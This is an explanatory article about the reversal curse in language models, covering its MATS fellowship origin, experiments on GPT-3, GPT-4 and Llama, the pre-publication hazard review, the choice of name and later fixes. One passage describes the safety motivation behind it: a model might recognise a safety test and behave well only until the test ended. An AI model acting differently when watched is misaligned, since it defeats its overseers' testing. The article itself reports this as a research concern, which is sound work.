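# Naming, announcing and framing a safety-fellowship result: the case of the reversal curse

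## The result, the fellowship and the two audiences

The reversal curse is a failure of learning in large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A model whose training texts state a fact only as "A is B" does not become more likely to answer "A" when asked about B. For example, if those texts repeatedly say that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, always with the name first, the model can answer "Who was Olaf Scholz?" and still do no better than chance on "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?". Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the effect under that name in *The Reversal Curse* in September 2023 and demonstrated it in models from OpenAI and Meta.

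The paper came out of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and much of their work is on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Most machine-learning researchers don't read alignment work, but many read this paper, and some were still working on the problem in 2026. That makes it a useful case for anyone in a similar fellowship who is deciding whether to publish a finding, what to call it, where to post it and how much to say about safety.

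### Why word order matters to a language model

GPT-4, like most of the models people chat with, is an auto-regressive language model: a model trained to predict each next piece of text from the text before it. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words. Such a model gives a text of n tokens the probability

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training nudges the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this product rises for the texts in the training set. If a text puts A before B, the product contains a factor for B given A. It contains none for A given B, so a training step on that text rewards the model for producing B after A and does nothing directly for the opposite order. The step could still help with the opposite order as a side effect, if the model stored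 the fact in a form that works from either end. Nothing in the formula settles whether it does.

The team only briefly sketched a mechanism. A training step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it includes information about B. It would make sense for the same step to change the representation of B too, but the step depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B.

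Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous, mixed collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set. Most of the team's experiments use fine-tuning because an experimenter can invent a fact, train the model on it in one order only, and be certain that the other order never appeared in the training data.

All of this work distinguishes in-context reasoning, which draws conclusions from facts in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), from out-of-context reasoning, which draws conclusions from facts that appeared in the model's training data but not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, with no room to write out any steps. To answer Camilo José Cela, the model has to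 combine two facts that are not in the question.

The reversal curse appears only out of context, when a model has seen "A is B" in training but not in the prompt. When the team put an invented fact into the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order, GPT-3 answered correctly every time at every size except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions.

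### The three experiments

For the main experiment, the team invented people and descriptions of them, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They divided the facts into three subsets of 30. One subset always put the name before the description, another always put the description first, and the last stated every fact both ways. The team wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact per order, which made 3,600 short documents. They included the both-ways subset because seeing many facts stated in either order might have helped the model generalize to the other facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all the documents and tested it on ten new phrasings of each one-directional fact.

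These are the scores for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. An answer counted only if it matched exactly.

| Order in the training texts | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | about 0% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | about 0% |

The gap between 96.7% and 50.0% is probably of little interest, because a model that has to reproduce a whole description word for word has more chances to make a mistake than one that has to produce a name.

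A model that scores zero could still have learned something, because training might have made the correct name more likely without making it the most likely. To check, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and to a randomly chosen wrong one. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three at each of four sizes of GPT-3. In eleven of the twelve, the correct name was on average slightly *less* probable than the random one. With only 30 names in each comparison, the team could have missed a very small effect, but the results give no hint of hidden learning.

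The result was negative, so critics could reply that some other set-up would have worked. The team tried a fair number of them. They varied the training settings, changed the format to questions and answers, and repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1. They also built a much larger data set of 40,000 documents, on which the smallest GPT-3 again scored 0.0% in reverse. The outcome was the same with a different training method, which tunes only a short stretch of input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The OpenAI fees for this experiment came to roughly $100, which is well within reach of a fellowship project.

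The main weakness is that a few thousand synthetic documents are a poor stand-in for pretraining, as the paper acknowledges. Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, had just studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training document contributes to a given output. Documents that mentioned A before B had a large influence on whether the model produced B after A, and documents with the opposite order had far less. That method relies on a chain of approximations and the models were private, so neither study is conclusive alone, but their agreement strengthens the evidence because they have different weaknesses.

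The second experiment tested real facts on GPT-4, a model people were already using. The team asked it who the parents of 1,000 celebrities were. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the team gave it the parent and asked for a child, GPT-4 named the celebrity 33% of the time. That figure is generous, because a parent may have several children, so the team asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

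This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, and the authors called it tentative. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the order in which these names appeared in GPT-4's training data. The web plausibly mentions celebrities before their parents far more often than the reverse, in which case the reversal curse would produce this gap, but the experiment can't rule out other causes. The headline example was also a poor choice because Cruise's mother appears under several names. One author later conceded this and said they should have highlighted a different family.

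The third experiment tested whether the problem extends from facts to instructions. The team fine-tuned Llama-1, in three sizes up to 30 billion weights, on instructions for how to answer particular questions. Some instructions gave the question before the required answer, and others gave the answer first. At test time the model got only the question. With question-first instructions it gave the required answer more than 80% of the time, and with answer-first instructions less than 7%. Some of the answer-first successes may have been guesses, because the answers were clearly related in meaning to the questions. Longer training didn't help. Over 20 passes through the data, the answer-first score varied between 0 and 7% and never settled.

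This experiment is the closest of the three to the project that led to the discovery. That project was about whether a model will act on instructions it has only read about.

### Where the finding came from

That project studied situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. Developers test models for safety before release, and the worry is that a model could recognise a test and behave well only until it ended. It might recognise the test because research papers and code describing safety tests are all over the web, and so end up in training data. The model would have to apply what it learned in training to a prompt that doesn't mention it. This is called out-of-context reasoning, and Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set out to measure it in *Taken out of context*.

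They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked the models to reply as Pangolin. The models had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. When the training set repeated the same description, the largest GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a model with no fine-tuning. When the team rewrote each description in 300 different ways, this rose to 17%. They did not know why paraphrasing mattered so much.

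During this work, Balesni and Stickland ran into the reversal problem. A model fine-tuned on the sentence that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014 did not produce his name when the prompt began with the mayor of Icardsville. The team reported this in a few lines among the limitations and future work of *Taken out of context*, calling it the "Curse of Reversal", and advised anyone who paraphrases training data to also shuffle the order of the items. Their fuller paper on the problem followed within the same month.

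Berglund, Tong and colleagues reposted the introduction to *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* on the discussion site LessWrong. In the comments, Evans wrote that the specific case interested him less than the general question of which out-of-context inferences models make. Having found some that they do make, he wanted to know the limits. On this view, the reversal curse is one limit of an ability that matters for safety.

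In his primer, Evans also credits Grosse's group with discovering the effect, along with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies. The three groups found it in 2023 by different routes, so priority alone doesn't explain why one paper became the standard reference.

### What the fellowship contributed

MATS stands for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. In 2022 it was a joint venture of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and was known as SERI MATS. According to its description of the winter 2022–23 programme, scholars would spend six weeks in part-time online training, then eight weeks full-time in Berkeley, from early January to late February. A mentor would choose their initial research direction and meet them for one or two hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered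 stipends of $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 for Berkeley. Evans was a listed mentor. MATS later put the cohort at 58 scholars and 17 mentors.

*Asa Cooper Stickland*, MATS's short profile of one of the fellows, traces both papers to that cohort and to Evans's mentoring. The reversal paper has seven authors, four of whom appear as MATS fellows on the programme's page for it: Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and Stickland. The other three were Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, Tomasz Korbak of the University of Sussex, and Evans, then at Oxford. The distinction between fellow and colleague was loose, and Evans's homepage lists all six of his co-authors as mentees from 2023.

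In the acknowledgements, the authors thank SERI MATS for "extensive support across the duration of this project". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided computing hardware, and OpenAI provided credits for using GPT-3 and GPT-4. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded part of the work. Berglund designed and ran the first two experiments and did much of the writing. Evans managed the project and also wrote a good deal.

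The Berkeley phase ended on 24 February 2023, and the paper appeared almost seven months later, in late September. The programme allowed two-month extensions, but even with one, the fellows must have finished the paper after the scheduled fellowship was over, while they were moving on to jobs and degrees. Anyone planning a publication from a fellowship of this length should expect to finish it after the fellowship ends.

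MATS has grown a great deal since 2023, and the questions that Evans's group faced then now come up dozens of times a year. It now runs three cohorts a year, and for autumn 2026 it offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. By its own count, MATS had supported 446 fellows before summer 2026, who had co-authored more than 150 papers.

### Who was going to read it

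The larger of the two audiences is machine-learning researchers in universities and companies. They find new papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review, and to a large extent through Twitter threads in which authors summarise their results. They treat acceptance at a few peer-reviewed conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, as a lasting mark of quality. They want to know whether a result is new and whether it holds across models. If it does, they ask what causes it and how to get rid of it.

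Later work shows these priorities. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that even a very small model can avoid the problem if its training data follow a certain recipe. They used that recipe to raise a model of one billion weights from near zero to 50% on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) examines the cause, describing a controlled study in which models understood inverse relations well enough and failed because of the order of their training texts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training a model to predict in both directions improves its scores. But the model seems to store the forward and reverse facts separately, which suggests that it has learned two facts where a person would say there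 is one. The 2023 result still holds for models trained on one order only. These researchers treat it as a puzzle about learning, and they find it interesting without reference to situational awareness.

Alignment researchers are a much smaller group. They read arXiv and Twitter too, but a good part of their discussion happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical posts. Authors post a summary or extract there, and readers argue with them in the comments, often at length and often within hours. These readers ask what a result implies for the risks of future systems. They also ask whether publishing it will advance AI capabilities more than safety, a question conference reviewers rarely raise.

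One reader of *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* asked which alignment concept the experiment was supposed to test, and whether it was "a capabilities check only". Another asked the authors why they had done the work and published it. A third commenter liked the paper because limits of this sort give alignment researchers a concrete place to start when they think about how a model represents the world, but warned against reading it as a sign that powerful AI is far off.

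It would be wrong to draw the line between the groups too sharply. Some people belong to both. Neel Nanda, who works on the inner mechanisms of language models, explained the effect on Twitter as a look-up table with separate entries for each direction, and another reader then pasted his thread into the LessWrong comments. LessWrong readers also raised plenty of purely technical points, such as exactly which part of each training example the model had learned to predict. Still, the expectations differ enough that one text will rarely satisfy everyone, and Evans's habit has been to give each paper a Twitter thread and a blog post of its own. For the reversal curse all three came out within three days:

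- 21 September 2023: the paper appears on arXiv.
- 22 September 2023: Evans announces it in a Twitter thread.
- 23 September 2023: the introduction goes up on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*.
- December 2023: the team takes the work to two NeurIPS workshops, with Berglund and colleagues at one on tracing model behaviour to its sources and *The Reversal Curse* at another on the failures of large models.
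- May 2024: the authors present it as a poster at the main ICLR conference.

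## Deciding whether to publish

In their list of who did what, Berglund and colleagues credit two team members, Balesni and Evans, with contributing to an information hazard review, a check before publication of whether spreading a result could do harm. They don't say what the review covered.

In biology, a review before publication might ask whether a stranger could use a result to hurt people. That danger doesn't arise from the finding that GPT-3 can't name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, but AI safety researchers also worry about a slower kind of harm. Many alignment researchers think that the faster AI improves, the less time they will have to learn how to control it, so a result that helps developers build stronger models can do harm even if everyone who uses it means well. A review of this kind of result has to estimate how much it will help people who work on safety, how much it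 will help people who work on capabilities (what AI systems are able to do), and how soon both groups would have learned it anyway. Findings about flaws are hard to judge because a clear description of a weakness also shows developers what to fix.

### The objection and the reply

The LessWrong reader who asked Berglund, Tong and colleagues why they had published the work thought this kind of research could have "a huge impact on capabilities" and a much smaller, indirect one on safety. One of the authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that the gain in understanding language models outweighed the cost. They didn't expect the finding to advance capabilities much, for three reasons:

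- People hadn't noticed the flaw until then, so it probably wasn't holding models back.
- Training data present many facts in both orders, so the flaw rarely matters in practice.
- Bidirectional models such as Google's BERT probably don't have it. BERT learns by filling in blanks with text visible on both sides, so it has to predict the A in "A is B" as well as the B. If curing the flaw brought large gains, developers could already have had them by switching to such models.

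All three reasons are about the downsides of publishing. The only benefit the author gave was that the result shows how the models' cognition differs from ours, which helps with understanding their "psychology".

The reply also left out what is probably the best argument for publishing. An author wrote elsewhere in the thread that other groups had found the effect independently and that it was "a basic result once you start exploring this space". Allen-Zhu and Li's paper came out a few days after the team's own, so silence would have kept the finding secret for less than a week. The team could control how much attention the finding got, so a hazard review should cover the title and the announcement as well as the experiments.

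### Was the flaw holding models back?

The first reason is that a model could do well on every standard test and still have the flaw. As a co-author pointed out on LessWrong, people write benchmarks about things they care about, and a large training set tends to cover those things in both orders.

A more direct check is to remove the flaw and see what else improves. Six months after the team's paper, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this at Meta in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing the word order turns Mary Lee Pfeiffer into Pfeiffer Lee Mary, and a model that has learned the scrambled name has trouble producing the real one. They therefore tried a version that reverses the sentence but keeps each name intact, and one that takes less processing, which cuts the text into random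 chunks and reverses their order. On a toy task with invented three-word names, ordinary training scored 0%, word-by-word reversal 16.9% and name-preserving reversal 100%.

Name-preserving reversal only partly fixed the reversal curse. On biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name, an ordinary model never recovered the full name from the details. With name-preserving reversal, the model recovered it 99% of the time when given all six details, but 0% of the time when given only the date of birth. The model seems to link the name to the whole set of details rather than to each one separately.

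Golovneva and colleagues then pretrained models of 1.4 billion weights on real text and asked them about celebrities and their parents. These are the scores when each model had ten attempts at a question:

| Training | Asked for the parent | Asked for the celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same text | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary, same amount of computing | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Reversed, mostly word by word, with 5% name-preserving | 3.8% | 10.4% |
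| Reversed in random chunks | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The first two rows differ because reverse training uses every text twice and so takes about twice the computing. A developer could use that extra computing to train on new text instead. Golovneva and colleagues report that reverse training also helped on standard benchmarks, but only compared with a model trained on the same text once. When both models used the same amount of computing, the large gains they report are on reversal tasks. They recommend the method to developers who run out of text before they run out of computing.

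This mostly supports the author's first reason. It also fits the prediction of a LessWrong commenter who doubted that any fix would bring large gains on benchmarks that don't specifically require reversing, except perhaps trivia questions. A developer short of training text would gain something, so publishing had some downside. But Allen-Zhu, a co-discoverer of the effect, worked on the Meta paper, so Meta might well have done the work without the MATS team.

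### Facts that appear in one order only

The authors had partly conceded the second reason. They wrote that repetition in different orders may mask the flaw for useful information, but that most names get few mentions and some information will rarely appear in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues make the same argument from Zipf's law, under which a few items get most of the mentions and the rest get hardly any. Many facts are therefore mentioned so rarely that they appear in only one order. Text that people always recite in the same order has the same problem. In March 2024 Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line of the US anthem before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", and it gave the wrong one, though it could give the quoted line when given the one before it.

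One of the authors raised a more serious case on LessWrong. A model doing original scientific research will need some facts that are new or underrated, and those facts will appear rarely in its training data. The second reason is weakest here, and developers care a great deal about this use.

The reply didn't mention an easy workaround, though. Another commenter suggested using Bing, meaning a model with web search, to learn about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Search puts the fact in the prompt, where models can reverse it. That removes much of the practical harm, at least for facts that a search engine can find from the half the user knows.

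### Models that learn in both directions

The third reason combines a factual claim, which has held up, with an inference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the curse to next-token prediction and proposed that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, might escape it. In 2026 Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a BERT model with 340 million weights on the MATS team's data about invented celebrities, and it answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly. Google's Gemma-3, with 4 billion weights, stayed near 0% with ordinary training.

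Masked diffusion models, a newer design, also do better. Developers train them by hiding random tokens anywhere in a text for the model to restore, so the model sometimes has to produce A with B in view. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attempts to explain the advantage mathematically. It also cautions that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". As a LessWrong commenter noted, a white horse is a horse, but a horse isn't necessarily a white horse. A model that swapped every pair would therefore make new mistakes.

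The inference is weaker, because developers' failure to switch to bidirectional models shows only that they expected to lose more than they would gain. They would lose a lot, since models like BERT are poor at writing long passages of text. A fix that kept the ordinary design would have far smaller drawbacks. Reverse training is one such fix, and two more have appeared since.

The first is masked fine-tuning, in which each training example is a copy of the text with some words blanked out, followed by the complete text. The model learns to predict the complete copy in the usual left-to-right way. With this method, Gemma-3 reached 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words, where BERT scored 60.2%. When Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the procedure so that it never hid A, reversal scores fell to 0% for both models. The method gives the model practice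 at producing A from B, so it doesn't show that the model can deduce one direction from the other.

The second fix comes closer to that. Ma and colleagues added sentences that state nothing new, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to training data that otherwise gave facts in only one direction. They call these sentences an identity bridge and say theirs is the first method to break the curse in an auto-regressive model without changing the training procedure or including reversed data.

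A simplified version with one couple shows why it can work. Picture the model's memory as a grid with a row for each name it might see and a column for each name it might produce:

| Name in the question | Strength of "Alice" | Strength of "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" only requires the grid's Alice-to-Bob entry to be 1. Of all the grids that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the grid's singular values. Here the norm is 1 + x, where x is the Bob-to-Alice entry (taken as zero or more), so x stays at 0 and the model can't name Bob's wife. The identity sentences change the other two entries from 0 to 1. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, if x is 0, but only 2 if x is 1. The smallest grid now includes the reverse fact, and the words "husband" and "wife" determine which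 of the two names the model outputs.

The proof covers any number of pairs in a single-layer model. It assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which will be only roughly true of real models. That may partly explain why the one-billion-parameter model reached only 50%. One of the suggested bridge sentences, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to teaching the reverse relation, although it never mentions Bob.

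The reply was right that a cure existed in 2023 and that developers hadn't wanted it badly enough, but it wrongly assumed that the resources it required would stay the same.

### The failure in 2026

Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse. In the Gemma-3 result from April 2026, the model failed even though its training data stated many other facts in both orders. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the strongest models of 2026. Asking one of them about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would prove little, because the paper and the discussion of it have since put her name before his on many web pages. A fair test needs invented facts, or facts so obscure that nobody has written about them in both orders.

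Anyone who fine-tunes a model can avoid the problem by writing each fact in both orders, and anyone who uses one can put the fact in the prompt. Neither counts as a solution by the team's definition. When a LessWrong commenter suggested training on reversed text, Lukas Berglund (lberglund) agreed that it would probably work, but explained that the team had been looking for a counterexample to the curse rather than a workaround. Of the fixes above, only the identity bridge would count as a counterexample, and it works about half the time.

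### Questions to answer before publishing

A fellow with a similar result could start with these questions.

- How soon would someone else publish it? Here the answer was days, which makes most of the capabilities objection moot. The team may not have known about Allen-Zhu and Li, but they could have guessed that a flaw they had run into by accident would turn up elsewhere.
- What is the obvious fix, and what else would it improve? One LessWrong commenter called the work "a bit too half-baked" for the attention it got, because the team hadn't checked whether reversed text would cure the problem. A small trial would have given Balesni and Evans some evidence about the capabilities cost, where the reply could only argue from what developers hadn't noticed or done. Publishing the trial would also have handed developers a tested method, so this may be an experiment to run for the review and leave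 out of the paper.
- Does the flaw limit an ability that you would prefer models not to have? The reply considered only general performance. But Ma and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, reversal with the identity bridge is equivalent to a problem in out-of-context reasoning, the ability behind the team's original safety worry. A cure for the curse could strengthen that ability slightly even if no benchmark score moved.
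- What will a safety researcher do differently after reading it? "Understand the psychology of language models" is too vague to weigh against a cost. A more concrete answer was available: anyone who tests what a model has picked up from its training data should ask in both directions, because a model that fails in one may know the fact in the other.
- Who will do the review, and where will they write down the answer? Both people credited with this one were authors, who naturally wanted to publish, and a colleague from outside the project could have read the draft with less at stake. The team's public reasons exist only because a stranger asked for them in a comment section. A paragraph in the LessWrong post would have been enough, and the authors could have written it before anyone objected.

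## Choosing the name

The team already had a working name for the finding, the "Curse of Reversal", from *Taken out of context*. For the new paper, they changed it to "Reversal Curse" and put it at the front of the title.

A researcher can search for a label like this, cite it, or repeat it to a colleague who has never opened the paper. *Ten tips for a text-mining-ready article*, a guide to writing papers that software can process, compares the name "orthostatic hypotension" with a description of the same thing, an immediate drop in systolic blood pressure on standing. The name is easier to find because different authors will word the description differently. The guide also shows that abbreviations can be ambiguous. "AML" often means acute myeloid leukemia, but authors also use it for a kind of tumour, part of a heart valve and three different drugs, so readers have to guess if a paper doesn't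 define it.

The name "reversal curse" has a slightly different risk. It sounds self-explanatory, so people repeat it without checking how the team defined it.

### Two words

"Reversal" describes the test, which is to train a model on a fact in one order and ask for it in the other. Someone who had heard only the name could come close to designing the experiment. "Curse" adds the judgement that the failure is a defect and that ordinary effort won't remove it.

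The paper doesn't explain the choice, but "curse" has a long history in technical names. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote about the "curse of dimensionality". Checking ten values of each variable takes ten points for one variable, 1,000 for three and 10²⁰ for twenty. Economists talk about the "winner's curse", because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. In May 2023, four months before the MATS team's paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *The Curse of Recursion*, about the damage that builds up when models train on the output of other models. In all of these, the harm comes from the structure of the problem and happens even if people make no mistakes.

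That describes the reversal failure fairly well. The failure follows from left-to-right prediction, and neither bigger models nor more data helped. It's less clear that the failure is hard to escape, since a developer can write each fact in both directions. But Bellman's curse has workarounds too. Random sampling can estimate an average over twenty variables without visiting all 10²⁰ points, and people still call the problem a curse.

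Anyone who calls the failure a curse implies that it is a defect, and that claim is more contentious. One reader of the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues suggested that one-way memory might be a feature, because most relations don't run both ways and a model would have to learn which ones do. Another began to doubt that it was a problem once the first fixes came out.

### The definition and the title

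The definition is narrower than the name. Berglund and colleagues consider a transformer-based auto-regressive model (the transformer is the design behind GPT-3 and Llama) trained on sentences in which a description follows a name. Let d be the description, n the correct name and n′ a random name. The model has the reversal curse if

P(n | d) is no higher than P(n′ | d)

or in words, if a prompt containing the description makes the right name no likelier than a wrong one. The training texts must also contain no document that puts the description first, a condition Berglund spelled out on LessWrong when he explained what would count as a counterexample.

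This is a strict definition of failure. If training raised the probability of the correct name from one in a million to one in a thousand, while random names stayed at one in a million, the model would still get practically every question wrong, but it would not count as having the reversal curse. In the same LessWrong comment, Berglund gave a looser definition, that models "cannot infer" B → A from examples of A → B, which most people would say fits this model.

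The team also limited the definition to probabilities, which an experimenter can measure, and left open whether a model had deduced that "B is A". Language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could in principle make that deduction and still not produce the sentence.

The title includes hardly any of this. It follows the label with a one-line explanation, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. This is useful because people who copy the title copy both. Unfortunately, the explanation depends on the word "is".

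### The apple is red

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that "the apple is red" does not give you "red is the apple", and asked how a failure to reverse "A is B" could be "a basic failure of logical deduction", as the abstract then described it. Another checked their last ten tweets that used the construction and found ten different meanings of "is", most of which don't reverse. On Language Log, a linguistics blog that had reprinted the abstract by Berglund and colleagues, a reader noted that Socrates is a man, but nobody concludes that "man" means the same as "Socrates". To these readers, a model that doesn't reverse a sentence could simply be avoiding an unjustified inference.

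The authors answered that they had written each description to fit exactly one person. If Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Readers of Language Log made the same point, and one suggested using the article as a clue, since "the" usually signals identity and "a" signals membership of a group. It isn't a perfect clue. The abstract's example was that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, and another reader objected that the ninth was Friedrich Ebert if you start counting in 1871. The final version of the paper uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space, a description that doesn't depend on where anyone starts counting.

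The likelihood test gives a better answer because it works even if "is" is ambiguous to the model. A model that assigned only some probability to a sentence being reversible should still have made the right name slightly likelier than a random one. An author added on LessWrong that even a one-way relation should make some statements in the other direction likelier. "A mothered B" doesn't make "B mothered A" true, but it does make it likelier that B knows A, likes A or is related to A. The team detected no increase in likelihood of any kind.

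The commenter with the apple also argued, more subtly, that if the training data never contain "B is A", the absence is evidence that the sentence is wrong. This is a fair point about how often the reversed sentence should appear. But when someone asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model has to give some name, and the absence is no reason to prefer a random name to Hawthorne's.

After reading the description of the experiment, the commenter agreed that a good model would reverse these sentences and that not doing so was "some sort of failure", but still disputed the kind of failure. They thought that people reverse such sentences because they know what composers and chancellors are, and that a model would need the same detailed knowledge more than it needed logic. The paper's wording moved partly in this direction too. The first abstract twice described the result as a failure of logical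 deduction, and the final one doesn't, although the introduction still offers that reading as "one perspective".

By then the logical reading had spread. Within a week of the paper's appearance, the Language Log post called it one of the clearest recent arguments for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules of logic. A result about word order in training data gives limited support to that argument, especially when the same models have no trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt.

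### Two plainer names

The other two groups that found the effect in 2023 chose drier words. Grosse's group reported it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* under the heading "Sensitivity to Word Ordering". They made up the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how strongly various training sentences would push a model towards completing it. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence than those that put it last. Deleting the words about the presidency from the name-first sentences didn't change their influence, which suggests that it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. The effect also appeared in translation. Swapping the languages in training texts that had English followed by Mandarin reduced the texts' influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation by at least a factor of ten.

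"Sensitivity" describes a measurement, which suits the evidence. Grosse's group warned that their method covers only small changes around the finished model, so a model might still learn to generalize across word orders in ways the method misses. But a heading deep inside a long paper about something else is hard to cite.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, called the task "inverse search" and listed it as one of four ways a model might use stored knowledge, alongside retrieval, classification and comparison. In an inverse search, the model must identify a person from their attributes after training on texts that always give the name first. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question supplied all of a person's attributes and asked only for a first name. They also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, and it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time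 and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

"Inverse search" is arguably a more accurate name than "reversal curse". It avoids the word "is", and Allen-Zhu and Li built the condition about training order into it, so they no longer count the task as inverse if the training texts put some attributes before the name. But the phrase sounds like a database operation and doesn't indicate whether models do the task well or badly. It also isn't in their paper's title, and they mention in a footnote that a concurrent study had called a similar result the "reversal curse".

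When Allen-Zhu later worked with Golovneva and colleagues on a fix, they put "Reversal Curse" in the title. The label had clearly caught on, but not necessarily because it was better than the alternatives. The MATS team gave the effect a whole paper, while one of the other groups gave it a subsection and the other a quarter of a paper. Anyone who wanted to cite this one effect would probably have chosen the MATS paper even if its title had been dull.

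### What later papers mean by it

Researchers adopted the name quickly but the definition much more slowly. Golovneva and colleagues replaced "A is B" with "A has a feature B", which already excludes some of the apple examples. In November 2023, two months after the original paper, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* described the concept as "somewhat ambiguously defined" and proposed a general version. For any relation R with an inverse, a model has the curse if it handles "a R b" well but has difficulty with the inverse statement about b and a.

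This avoids the ambiguity of "is", because a relation can have an inverse without being symmetric. If Alice is taller than Bob, then Bob is shorter than Alice. But the new version drops both the condition about training order and the comparison with a random name. GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son therefore counts as an instance of the curse by definition, although the original paper offered it only as tentative evidence.

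Other papers went back towards the original. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) uses documents of the form "A is B" about invented celebrities like the MATS team's, with the same rule that each description fits one person. In its experiments, models could pick out the reversed answer in a multiple-choice question, but only for facts that the training texts stated name first. A model can therefore fail to produce a name that it can recognise, so a definition of the curse has to specify the test to settle whether such a model has it.

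*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) still puts the label in quotation marks, as people do with a term they aren't sure will last. By 2026 the quotation marks had mostly gone. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* uses "A is B" to stand for any fact that has a valid reverse question, such as which country has Paris as its capital. Ma and colleagues come closest to the MATS team's standard, with a theorem that expresses the original likelihood test as an equation. They prove that, in their simple model, training in one direction leaves a margin of exactly zero between the right answer to the reverse question and every wrong answer.

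The name's looseness causes confusion when it is applied to new kinds of model. The MATS team limited their claim to auto-regressive models. *DiffER* (2026) applies the name to diffusion language models and defines it as an inability to generalize from A → B to B → A. So one paper from early 2026 is about how diffusion models mitigate the reversal curse, and another is about the reversal curse in diffusion models. They needn't contradict each other, because a model can do better than chance on reversed questions and still do worse on them than on forward ones. But a reader who knows only the name would think one of the papers had to be wrong.

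### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, proposed a wider name for a wider failure. By the rules of probability, there are two equally good ways to work out how likely it is that two tokens x₁ and x₂ appear together:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

Each side is a factorization, a way of splitting one joint probability into a chain of predictions. Ordinary training fits only the left-hand side, so the model's predictions on the right-hand side need not agree with it. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders (more than three million for ten tokens), and left-to-right training covers one of them. Kitouni and colleagues say that a model has the factorization curse if its predictions in some other order multiply to a different joint probability than its predictions in the training order. The reversal curse is the case where the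 model must predict an earlier piece of text from a later one.

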